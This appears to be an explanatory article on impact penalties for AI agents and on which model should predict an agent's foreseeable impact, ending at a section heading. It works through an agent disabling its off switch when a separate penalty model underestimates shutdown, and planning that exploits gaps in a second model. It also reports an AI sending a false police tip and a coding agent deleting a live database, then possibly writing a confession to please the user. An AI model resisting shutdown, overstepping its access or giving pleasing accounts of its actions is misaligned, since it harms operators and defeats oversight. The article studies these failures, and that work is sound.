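# Choosing the model that defines an AI agent's foreseeable impact

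## What it means to measure impact with a model

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to the change the agent is likely to cause in the world. The purpose is to get an agent that does its task and otherwise leaves things roughly as they would have been. A penalty can only steer a decision if it is available before the agent acts, so it rests on a prediction. The model of the world that makes this prediction is the reference model. (The phrase has a separate meaning in the fine-tuning of language models, where the reference is a fixed policy and a penalty, of the kind that *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes, limits how far training moves away from it.)

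There are three main candidates for the model that defines an agent's foreseeable impact. The agent's own model is the set of predictions it has learned and uses to plan, and it changes as the agent learns. A designer-supplied model is a simulator, causal model or classifier that people build or approve and the agent does not update. An idealized predictor is a hypothetical reasoner that draws the best conclusions from stated evidence, with few or no limits on computation. The three can predict different amounts of change from the same action, so the same penalty formula can lead to different behavior depending on which model it uses.

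### Side effects and the penalty

Most research on impact penalties concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers usually define the reward in terms of the task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to carry a box across a room without breaking vases. If the reward depends only on the box, the agent loses no reward for side effects such as breaking a vase to save a second.

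Designers who add vases to the reward would also have to add everything else in the room. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that whoever specifies a task has to specify both what should change and what should stay the same, and that the second list is very long. Instructions in plain language are incomplete in the same way. In July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms.

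An impact penalty replaces the list with a general charge for change:

total reward = task reward − λ × predicted impact

The penalty weight λ, which some papers write as μ or β, sets how much each unit of predicted impact lowers the agent's utility. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) use the form U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task and R measures impact. They put an upper bound on u but not on R, so that success at the task, however great, cannot outweigh an enormous impact.

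A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, so a rule against irreversible changes would forbid both. With a suitable weight, a penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large reward for making the omelette.

The penalty's weight, λ, is hard to set. If it is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the side effects return. A designer can start high and lower λ until the agent begins to work, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be so narrow that a single step down takes the agent from idleness to dangerous behavior. A penalty that reduces harm can also make agents less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes language-model agents that do each other favors, some of which harm an absent team. An explicit penalty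 on that harm cut its rate from 43.9% to 24.1% among the favors designed as traps. It also cut the share of favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents who asked for help fell by the same amount.

### States, policies and values

The formal versions of these penalties use the same few terms. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, where the box is, and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and researchers usually assume that doing nothing is one of the available actions. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action.

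The value of a state is the total future reward an agent can expect from that state if it acts as well as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less. A Q-value is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Both are relative to a goal. A state with a broken vase may have a high value for the goal of delivering boxes and none for the goal of displaying flowers. Both are also forecasts, since they depend on the transition model's predictions.

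### Baseline, deviation measure and prediction model

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) divides the measurement of impact into three parts: a baseline, which is the default world used for comparison; a deviation measure, which measures the difference from that baseline; and a model that predicts what an action will do.

The simplest baseline is the starting state of the agent's environment. But the environment also changes on its own, and with this baseline those changes count as the agent's impact. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with a starting-state baseline takes the dish off the belt to prevent it.

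One can instead compare the present with the world in which the agent never acted. The customer then eats in both worlds, and the agent has no reason to interfere. But this comparison has a different fault, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another of their environments, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a moving belt to keep it from breaking. The vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as impact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

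*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the current state, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once and gains nothing by undoing it. Some effects are delayed, as when an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. To capture these effects, one uses a model to simulate what follows from the action and from doing nothing, with the agent idle afterward in both cases, and compares the outcomes.

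Doing nothing can still be harmful. Lindner and colleagues note that for an agent driving on a highway, it probably means a crash. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the side-effects literature uses a baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a reference value for judging performance.

The deviation measure turns the difference between two situations into a number, and a bad choice of measure can make that number meaningless. Naiff and Goel retell Armstrong's example of an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human is trivial by comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest tracking millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai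 stock exchange, and comparing their probabilities with the AI on and with the AI off.

The two best-known penalties measure changes in value instead. Krakovna and colleagues write the general form as a weighted sum:

impact = Σ wₓ · f( Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(after the action) )

Here x runs over a set of sources of value, Vₓ is the value of a situation according to source x, wₓ is the weight of that source, and f determines how a rise or fall counts. Particular choices give particular penalties:

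- In relative reachability, x runs over all states, Vₓ is how readily the agent can reach state x, and f counts only losses.
- In attainable utility preservation (AUP), x runs over a set of other goals, the auxiliary goals, Vₓ is how well the agent could pursue goal x, and f is the absolute value, so gains and losses both count.

AUP penalizes gains in ability because of cases like shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that it will be shut off in a moment if it does nothing. Hiding would make it better able to pursue almost any goal, and Turner and colleagues want to penalize that gain. Other variants also compare acting with doing nothing. The agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) subtracts the imagined Q-value of doing nothing from that of acting, with the aim of punishing only negative effects.

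This formula uses the prediction model to predict both the situation after the action and the baseline, since nobody can observe the world in which the agent did nothing. The values also depend on the model, because how well an agent could pursue a goal from some state depends on what would happen next (in practice, both penalties use learned estimates of these values). Naiff and Goel assume that the agent's own world model will make these predictions, and add that such a model is necessarily imperfect, since no agent has access to the true workings of the universe.

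### Foreseen, foreseeable and actual impact

Armstrong and Levinstein treat the prediction as the measure of impact itself, not as a stand-in for the real effect, so even a perfect penalty would not penalize everything the agent in fact changed. Everything an agent does or fails to do alters the whole future, because small differences grow. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger disturbs the weather, delays a conception by seconds and so changes who is born. If all such effects counted, every action would have a vast impact and the penalty would not separate careful actions from reckless ones.

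Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a very close election. On the morning of the vote, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who chooses Alice over Bob partly because breakfast was apricots rather than biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but they argue that it should not count as high impact, because many minor things could have swung such a close election. So they ask which changes one could predict beforehand from the fact that the AI is on. Before the vote, Alice's chance of winning is about the same with the AI on or off. The penalty compares those two probabilities, so it is close to zero even though the breakfast changed the winner.

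The example depends on what the predictor knows. Anyone who knew how apricots affect this voter, and that the count would come down to one ballot, could have foreseen the result, and for such a predictor the breakfast is a high-impact act. It helps to keep three things apart:

- Actual impact is the difference the action really made, compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- Foreseen impact is what the agent itself predicted when it acted.
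- Foreseeable impact is what a given reference model predicts before the agent acts.

If the reference model is the agent's own, foreseen and foreseeable impact are the same thing. With any other reference model they can differ.

Moral philosophers make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines actual consequentialism as the claim that whether an act is right depends only on its actual consequences, as opposed to foreseen, foreseeable, intended or likely ones. The encyclopedia entry *Consequentialism* (2020) gives the example of someone who saves an infant who grows up to be the next Hitler. The rescue was the best choice given its expected consequences, but a terrible one given its actual consequences. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism* argues for judging acts by what people should reasonably have anticipated, because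 judgment is meant to encourage sound calculation in future, not to reward lottery winners. That argument applies easily to an impact penalty, which is only an incentive, but it doesn't settle whose expectations count as reasonable.

The impact an agent predicts, the impact a better-informed predictor would expect, and the actual impact can differ widely. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes the agent's later statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not read the provider's documentation.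 On that account, the agent foresaw only a small impact. But the volume held the live database, and the documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so a predictor that had read it would have expected a much larger loss. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours, after which the company got its data back. The agent's statement is weak evidence of what it predicted at the time. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can write to please the user.

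### A worked example with one vase

A robot has to cross a room. A shortcut past a vase earns a task reward of 1, and a detour well away from the vase earns 0.8. The only auxiliary goal is worth 10 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. The baseline is doing nothing, which leaves the vase intact, and λ is 0.5.

Let p be the chance that the shortcut breaks the vase. The auxiliary goal has an expected value of 10 × (1 − p) after the shortcut, compared with 10 at the baseline, so the penalty is 10p. The net reward of the shortcut is 1 − 0.5 × 10p, or 1 − 5p. The detour has no penalty, so its net reward stays at 0.8. Suppose the three reference models give different values for p.

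| Reference model | Chance of breakage | Penalty | Penalty × λ | Net reward of shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own model | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Shortcut |
| Designer-supplied model | 0.3 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Detour |
| Idealized predictor | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | −1 | Detour |

The robot takes the shortcut only when impact is measured with the agent's own model. The choice changes at a breakage chance of 0.04, where 1 − 5p equals 0.8. The designers' estimate and the idealized one differ by 0.1, but both are above 0.04, so the robot goes round the vase with either. The agent's own estimate would need to rise by only a little over 0.02 for the robot to do the same. An error in a reference model matters when it moves the estimate from one side of 0.04 to the other.

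Which models favor the detour depends on the penalty weight λ. With λ above 1, even the agent's own model would favor it, but this would also more than double the penalty on every other predicted change, including those the model gets right. The exact formula matters too. Turner and colleagues divide the AUP penalty by the total value of the auxiliary goals under inaction, which is 10 here, so λ would have to be 5 to keep the results in the table.

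The robot with the low estimate may also be correct. If the vase breaks only one time in fifty, the shortcut is the better choice by the designers' formula, and the other two models make the robot needlessly cautious. Even an idealized predictor's estimate, the best its evidence allows, can be far from the true frequency.

A penalty on the actual outcome would be 0 if the vase survived and 10 if it broke, for a net reward of 1 or −4. This penalty depends on luck and is unknown until the robot has crossed the room, so the robot still has to predict it when choosing a path. If it uses its own model, it expects a penalty of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and takes the shortcut as before. Over many crossings, it could learn the true frequency from the penalties, but some vases would break in the process. Krakovna and colleagues' formula lies partway between the two approaches. It measures deviation at the state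 the agent has reached one step after acting, but it still relies on predictions for the baseline and the reachability of other states.

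## The case for the agent's own model

An agent that plans already has a model of the world, so the simplest way to measure its impact is to use that model again. The agent predicts how an action will affect its task and everything else, then weighs one against the other. This arrangement sent the robot down the shortcut in the vase example, but two arguments favor it. First, the agent's foresight grows with its abilities, so its estimates of its own impact should improve as it becomes able to do more damage. Second, an agent with only one model uses the same predictions for its plans and its impact penalty.

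### Foresight and ability

An agent that can do more in the world usually has to predict more of it. Alexander Turner, who introduced AUP, expected the penalty to work worst in weak agents, which do not model how their abilities to pursue different goals are connected. He expected it to become robust somewhere below human level. He also expected it to help during training, because the agent would avoid an action as soon as it predicted large consequences, without waiting for a person to tell it that they are bad.

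Some theory supports tying foresight to ability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem that general agents contain world models to environments that the agent observes imperfectly. In one of its examples, the agent sometimes fails to detect its current state and so cannot tell whether its last move worked. But competence at some goals is only weak evidence of knowledge about everything else. For example, a robot can be excellent at delivering boxes without having learned what vibration does to a vase on a shelf.

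The agent's own model also has an advantage when the agent discovers an action its designers never considered. The agent needs some prediction about that action to decide whether to take it, and the penalty can use the same prediction. A model the designers built earlier may contain nothing relevant.

### No second model to exploit

Suppose the agent plans with its own model but a different model computes the penalty. When the agent searches for plans with a high net reward, the search favors plans whose effects the second model underestimates. The agent doesn't have to intend this, because such plans score higher than plans whose effects the second model predicts correctly.

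If the same model is used for planning and for computing the penalty, the agent can't deliberately cause an effect that the penalty model fails to predict. To choose an action for its effect, the agent must predict that effect, and the penalty is computed from the same prediction. The agent can still do deliberate harm if the auxiliary goals don't register it or the penalty weight is too low.

### Turner's formulation of AUP

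In Turner's 2018 version of AUP, the agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats. Its model p gives the probability of each possible observation, given everything the agent has done and observed so far and the action it is about to take. A goal u scores sequences of actions and observations from 0 to 1, and the agent can no longer score anything once it is off. The attainable value of a goal looks m steps beyond an action a₀:

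Qᵤ(a₀) = Σ(o₀) max(a₁) Σ(o₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ) [ P · u(a₀o₀ … aₘoₘ) ]

Here Σ(o) is a sum over possible observations, max(a) is a choice of the best action given what the agent has observed so far, and P is the product of the probabilities that p gives to the observations along the way. The agent computes the value backwards. For each possible last action, it averages the score over the final observations. It then picks the best of these actions, averages over the observations that could have come before, and repeats this back to a₀. The result is how well the agent expects to do if it drops its task after a₀ and pursues u instead.

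The penalty applies the stepwise inaction baseline to each action in the agent's plan. Turner's example is a plan to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. To work out the penalty for walking, the agent compares opening the door and then standing idle for two steps with opening the door, walking, and then standing idle for one step.

penalty = Σ wᵤ · | E[Qᵤ(without the action)] − E[Qᵤ(with the action)] |

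The sum runs over the auxiliary goals. The weight wᵤ is 2 to the power −ℓ(u), where ℓ(u) is the length of the goal's description, so complicated goals count for less. Turner's theory uses every computable goal, though his examples use only a few. (He also scales the penalty by the impact of a small reference action and carries past penalties forward.)

In one example, the agent can knock over a bucket of paint or enter a closet through a one-way door. The four equally weighted goals are a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it. Knocking over the bucket rules out only the unpainted square, so the penalty is 1/4. After entering the closet, the agent can no longer paint the square or get back outside, so the penalty is 1/2.

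The formula uses the model p to compute every expectation, both the averages inside Qᵤ and the outer averages over what the agent will observe while it carries out the plan. It takes these averages before taking their difference, so if an action is equally likely to raise a goal's attainable value from 0.5 to 1 or to lower it to 0, the expected value stays at 0.5 and the penalty is zero. The formula therefore doesn't penalize effects that could have gone either way, like the breakfast that happened to swing an election. But it also doesn't penalize a reckless gamble if the good and bad outcomes balance for each goal.

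Turner proves that an agent cannot change its ability to pursue its own goal without changing its ability to pursue some other goal. If an action makes the agent's goal more attainable, the agent must expect some high-scoring observation to become more likely. Any other goal that gives that observation a high score also becomes more attainable, and at least one such computable goal exists.

The proof only works if p is the same model throughout. A separate penalty model might predict the same observations whether or not the agent acted. The penalty would then be zero even though the agent's own model predicted a gain. Even with one model, the theorem guarantees a penalty above zero but not one in proportion to the harm, and it doesn't hold for a short list of auxiliary goals.

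We can use Turner's off-switch example to work out what a second model would change. The agent is in the leftmost of three squares and receives a reward of 1 for being there. It believes with probability q that a human will switch it off, after which it could not be in any square. Disabling the switch therefore raises its expected reward by q. It also raises the attainable value of each of three auxiliary goals, one for each square, by q, so the penalty is q. Turner's scaling doubles the penalty to 2q, so the agent loses q overall by disabling the switch, however likely it thinks shutdown is. If q is 0.95, it would gain 0.95 in expected reward and incur a penalty of 1.9.

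If a separate model computes the penalty and assigns shutdown a probability of r, disabling the switch gains the agent q and incurs a penalty of 2r. The agent therefore benefits from disabling the switch whenever r is less than half of q. For example, if the agent expects shutdown with probability 0.95 and the penalty model assigns it 0.1, the agent disables the switch because the gain of 0.95 exceeds the penalty of 0.2.

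Turner also considers an agent that wrongly puts the chance of shutdown at 0.001. Its penalty for disabling the switch is tiny, but so is its gain. When it sees the human getting ready to use the switch, its estimate jumps to nearly 1 and the penalty rises too. The agent leaves the switch alone because its estimates of the gain and the penalty agree, whether or not they are right.

Turner tested the penalty in small grid worlds. His planning agents had access to the simulator that ran those worlds, so their model was correct. The tests are evidence that the formula can produce careful behavior when the predictions are right, but they provide little evidence about an agent with a poor model.

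### Dynamic consistency and apparent rationality

In 2018 Turner also listed properties that a good impact measure should have, and two of them bear on the choice of model.

An agent is dynamically consistent if it expects to judge outcomes later as it does now. More exactly, for any action and any history of actions and observations, the expected utility it would compute for the action after that history must equal what it computes now, supposing that the history occurs. People are often inconsistent in this way. For example, someone may hope in the morning to go to bed early but know that by evening they will prefer to stay up. A dynamically inconsistent agent has a reason to interfere with its own later decisions.

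Turner proved that his version of AUP is dynamically consistent if the penalty's scaling stays constant. The agent's model changes as the agent learns, but he argues that the agent never expects the model to change in a particular direction. If it expected tomorrow's evidence to raise its estimate of some risk, it would raise the estimate today. So it has no reason to expect its future penalties to be systematically higher or lower than it now predicts.

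This property alone doesn't rule out a designer-supplied model, since a frozen model also gives the same answer today and tomorrow. But if the designers correct their model from time to time, an agent that has information the model lacks can often predict which way a correction will go. The agent then has a reason to act before its penalties rise or to wait until they fall.

Apparent rationality counts more directly against a frozen model. It means that the design should look reasonable from the agent's position and should not depend on hacks. Turner's example of a hack is a hard-coded belief that the agent shouldn't stop people from pressing its off switch. More generally, the agent should not have to consult a part of its model that it is not allowed to update. Turner wanted this because he thought a measure with a reasonable design was more likely to fail gracefully. A designer could reply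 that nobody considers drivers irrational for obeying speed limits they can't change.

Turner later wrote that he no longer endorses this way of grading impact measures, so the list carries little authority. He also came to think it was a mistake to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, because in training a reward mostly determines how the system changes. This second change of mind affects the case for a single model, because the argument that there is no gap to exploit applies to an agent that calculates the penalty while it plans. If designers use the penalty only as a training signal, the trained agent may plan without ever calculating it.

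### Belief-AUP

Most agents outside a grid world cannot observe the full state of their surroundings. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts AUP to this situation as part of a design for a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or switch it off. The agent's utility has five parts: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact (Belief-AUP), and doing the task, which is weighted to count least.

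The basic setting is a game with one round. An AI assistant can act at once, which disables its off switch, or shut itself down, or wait for a human to reply "on" or "off". The assistant's belief b is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given what it has observed before its move. Its belief b′ is the distribution after it has moved and seen any reply. Each auxiliary function uᵢ gives a state a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 if the power supply is intact and 0 if it is not. With k such functions, the penalty is the average absolute change in their expected values:

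Belief-AUP = (1/k) · Σ | E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ] |

If a move lowers the assistant's confidence in the power supply from 0.9 to 0.5 and leaves one other auxiliary value unchanged, Belief-AUP is 0.2.

The baseline is the belief b, because Nayebi assumes that doing nothing leaves the world as it is. If the world changes on its own, this baseline has the same fault as a starting-state baseline.

Belief-AUP can also treat learning as impact. Suppose the off switch is the only auxiliary function and the assistant is 60% confident that it works. If the assistant waits and the human's reply reveals that the switch works, the assistant's confidence rises from 0.6 to 1. The Belief-AUP penalty is then 0.4, although nothing has happened to the switch. If the reply reveals that the switch is broken, the penalty is 0.6. Before waiting, the assistant therefore expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48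 just for learning whether the switch works.

Turner's order of operations avoids this by averaging the two possible later beliefs first. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, the same as before, so the penalty is zero. In Turner's version, information can add to the penalty only when it would make the agent better at pursuing some auxiliary goal than it would have been after doing nothing.

Nayebi's first theorem includes the result that an optimal assistant leaves its predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. The example also shows that this result needs a further assumption, such as that the assistant is already certain about the switch or that replies carry no information about it. The proof relies on the fact that waiting never disables the switch, but the penalty measures the assistant's belief about the switch, which a human's reply can change. With a larger weight on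 waiting, the assistant would still wait, but the penalty would still not be zero.

Read literally, Nayebi's definitions avoid this difficulty by accident. The switch counts as working in a state if waiting and then receiving an "off" reply leads to a shutdown state. But the shutdown states include every state that this sequence can lead to. The switch therefore works in every state, and a rational assistant could never be only 60% confident that it works. The penalty can protect the switch only if the switch fails in some states.

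### What the error bounds cover

Nayebi's second theorem allows for an assistant that has learned its utility imperfectly and plans imperfectly. It covers a single round:

chance of failure ≤ C · (ε_ctrl + 4 · ε_model)

The assistant fails if it acts or shuts itself down instead of waiting, lies, or has a Belief-AUP penalty above zero. The planning error ε_ctrl is how far its policy falls short of the best one. The model error ε_model is the largest difference between the learned utility and the true one over all possible histories. C shrinks as the designers widen the gaps between the weights. If C is 2 and both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 10%.

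The third theorem covers T rounds, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per round. The model error is now divided by 1 − γ, and the bound is multiplied by the T-term sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …. With γ at 0.9, the sum is about 17 for ten rounds and about 1,740 for fifty, so a useful guarantee over a long task needs extremely small errors. When γ is 0.5 or more, the proof also relies on clipping the rewards.

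The paper's abstract describes learning parts of the utility to a given mean-squared error, but the theorems require a limit on the error in every history, which is a much stronger condition. A learned penalty can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in rare situations, where serious accidents often happen.

Neither theorem limits the error in the assistant's beliefs. The true utility contains Belief-AUP, which is defined by b and b′ even if those beliefs are wrong. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure, both before and after its move, that the power supply is intact, but the move has cut it. The correct value of Belief-AUP is still zero, so a learned penalty of zero has no model error, and the move is not a high-impact failure under either theorem.

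Nayebi concludes that the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of estimating the five parts accurately. But Belief-AUP requires learning both how to compute the penalty from beliefs and which beliefs to hold. In the definitions of *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which studies agents that revise their causal models, the agent values an action according to its current beliefs, while the true model determines what it then observes. The observation may correct the agent's beliefs, but only after it has acted.

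Language-model agents can also lose accuracy through their memory. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), existing memory systems store conclusions from noisy observations as if they were settled facts. An agent with such a memory can miss an impact that it would detect if it stored probabilities. Suppose an action lowers the chance that a backup exists from 0.9 to 0.6. The expected value of that backup falls by 0.3, but an agent whose memory records only that there is a backup, both before and after the action, computes a change of zero.

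### Harm the agent does not foresee

The main objection to using the agent's own model is that the agent is not penalized for harm it cannot foresee. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) holds that every model of a complex real-world setting is incomplete, whether built by people or learned by a machine, and that an agent's actions may therefore have harmful consequences it did not expect. A designer-supplied model has gaps too, but when the same model guides the agent's actions and defines the penalty, the gap that leads to a harmful action also removes the penalty for it. A second model with different gaps would sometimes catch the mistake, so relying on one set of predictions prevents exploitation but also removes an independent check.

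Armstrong and Levinstein, whose AI also calculates the penalty with its own probability estimates, regard limited foresight as partly a benefit. If the AI can't easily predict a fact, perhaps because it depends on a chaotic process, its estimates of the fact's probability with the AI on and off are likely to be similar, which makes the penalty small. They argue that this helps to separate an AI's small, inadvertent effects from the larger ones it brings about deliberately.

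This is a good reply for chaotic effects such as the apricot breakfast. Suppose the AI later learns to predict how breakfast sways the voter and serves apricots to elect Alice. Its estimate of Alice's chances now depends on whether the AI is on or off, so the penalty applies. A weaker penalty model that still treated the vote as unpredictable would miss the effect.

However, the reply contrasts small inadvertent effects with large deliberate ones, and some inadvertent effects are large. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's live database did not, by its own account, foresee the loss, although the outcome was not chaotic. When an agent predicts poorly, the penalty is small for a wiped database just as it is for a breakfast, so the penalty cannot separate harmless accidents from serious ones.

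Turner had a different reason not to worry much about inaccurate models. He thought an agent with a terrible model was unlikely to have a large impact unless someone placed it near the means to do so. This is plausible for an agent that must take many steps to gain power, since each step needs a correct prediction. But an agent that already has the credentials to delete a company's data needs very little foresight to do great damage, and its operators have already broken Turner's condition by giving it access.

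How much the objection matters also depends on whether the agent accounts for its own uncertainty. The robot in the vase example put the chance of breakage at 0.02 and would have taken the detour if its estimate had been above 0.04. If it had given even a 6% chance to the true figure being 0.4, its overall estimate would have been about 0.043, and it would have taken the detour. An agent that accounts for its uncertainty can therefore be careful without knowing the true figure. But this only helps with hazards that its model can represent. A robot whose model can't represent vibration gives no weight to the chance that a vase will fall after the robot has gone past.

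## The case for a model supplied by the designers

Designers who know that vibration can topple a vase can include vibration in their own model and use that model to compute the penalty. The robot is then penalized for the risk even if it hasn't learned to foresee it. This approach would also cover errors of perception. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that confuses 30 with 80 on speed signs, and so accelerates to 80 km/h in a low-speed area. A penalty based on the car's own beliefs would not reflect this error, so designers could base it on a map with the correct limits instead.

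### What people gain from a model they control

People can read a designer-supplied model and argue about its assumptions before they deploy the agent. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, any of which could be wrong. An explicit model at least lets others check those assumptions.

A fixed model also lets designers set the penalty weight λ in advance. In the vase example, the designers put the chance of breakage on the shortcut at 0.3. The shortcut's net reward is then 1 − 3λ, and the robot prefers the detour whenever λ is above about 0.067. This threshold stays the same as long as the model does. With the agent's own estimate of 0.02, λ has to be above 1. If the agent later lowers its estimate to 0.01, λ has to be above 2, so a weight that was safe at deployment may no longer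 be high enough.

With a fixed model, designers can also compute the penalty offline and find out before deployment if no penalty weight works. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that for some tasks no range of weights is safe. The mere fact that an AI did something might be reported and discussed, and might change economic policy or the development of AI. In that case, the AI could only do nothing or have a large impact.

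A designer-supplied model also lets designers control how detailed the penalty's features are. They usually want coarser features, because a penalty on very fine-grained ones treats trivial changes as impact. But Lindner and colleagues note that an advanced system may benefit from changing its own features to predict better, and the designers would then lose control of how fine-grained they are. With a designer-supplied model, the agent can change the features it plans with while the penalty keeps the old ones.

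A designer-supplied model can take several forms, and most of them leave some of the work to the agent.

| Form | What people fix | What still has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | The predictions and the variables | The plans to be scored |
| Causal diagram | Which effects are possible and which count | The size of each effect |
| List of variables | What to watch | The agent's forecasts of those variables |
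| Frozen classifier | How much impact a described outcome has | The description of the outcome |

### Simulators and approved world models

A full simulator predicts both the effects of an action and the baseline. Engineers already write such models by hand where they know or control the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers, self-driving cars, epidemics and particle physics as examples. They doubt that people can write models by hand for human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems.

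The analysis in *Towards Responsible AI* requires a correct model that captures everything relevant to the scenario. The paper cites realistic simulators and digital twins (detailed virtual copies of particular physical systems) as reasons for optimism. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable models of how AI systems affect their surroundings as a research goal, and adds that they are still hard to build.

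Simulators also have bugs. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that runs an agent and a separate planner on many generated tasks and compares their results. If the planner can do a task and the agent can't, the fault probably lies with the agent or its model, not the task. This helps find models that lead to bad plans. But if the planner and the agent use the same simulator, the comparison won't reveal effects missing from that simulator.

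Dalrymple and colleagues make the most developed proposal for a world model that people approve. Their design has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves, or gives a bound on the probability, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. They rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked:

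- Level 0 has no explicit model.
- Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2 is a learned source of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4 consists of models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law.
- Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

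Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme built on this idea. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) proposed that people and frontier AI together build a "gatekeeper", a specialized AI meant to understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ARIA had dropped a planned machine-learning phase because general frontier models would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway.

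The latest version of the plan dates from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, and has moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. The plan still allows a specification to cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a do-nothing counterfactual. An impact penalty makes the same comparison but penalises the difference instead of limiting it. People audit the specifications and assumptions, and while the system runs, a monitor checks whether new observations fit the model.

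According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. Software is a favorable case, since the code specifies much of what the system will do. Success with these projects would be weaker evidence about a robot in a furnished room. Dalrymple has become less hopeful about timing. NDTV's *AI Advancing Too Fast?* reports his view that economic pressure may not leave enough time for the science of full reliability, and that controlling the downsides is the next best thing.

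### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram requires less than a simulator. It shows the agent's decision, its utility and other variables as nodes, with arrows for causes. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses such diagrams to define an impact incentive. Let π′ be a baseline policy, δ a measure of distance and c a threshold. The agent has an incentive to impact a variable W if, in some circumstances, every optimal policy π gives

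E[ δ( W under π, W under π′ ) ] > c

Carey proves that the diagram allows such an incentive only if arrows lead from the decision to both W and some part of the agent's utility. People can therefore rule out some side effects just by looking at the diagram. But the test can't show how strong an incentive is, or even that it exists, so a penalty still needs numbers from another source. The test also depends on the diagram being correct. If the designers forget an arrow from the robot's route to the vase, the test rules out an impact that can happen.

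Diagrams are most useful for deciding which effects should count. Carey considers a recommender system that can change its users' opinions. An impact penalty compares a user's opinions with those the same user would have after seeing inert posts. The penalty gives the system an incentive to keep opinions near that baseline, even when politically motivated creators are pushing them away. Designers could instead stop rewarding the system for clicks gained by changing opinions. The system would then have no incentive to manipulate anyone, but opinions could still drift. Designers have to choose between these approaches, and an agent that only learned to predict opinions would have no basis for the choice.

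Nobody can observe what a particular user would have thought after seeing other posts. Carey therefore compares the distributions of opinions under the two policies, which an experiment can measure. The method still requires people to know the causal structure, and Carey accepts that some situations don't fit any fixed diagram.

### Twenty billion questions

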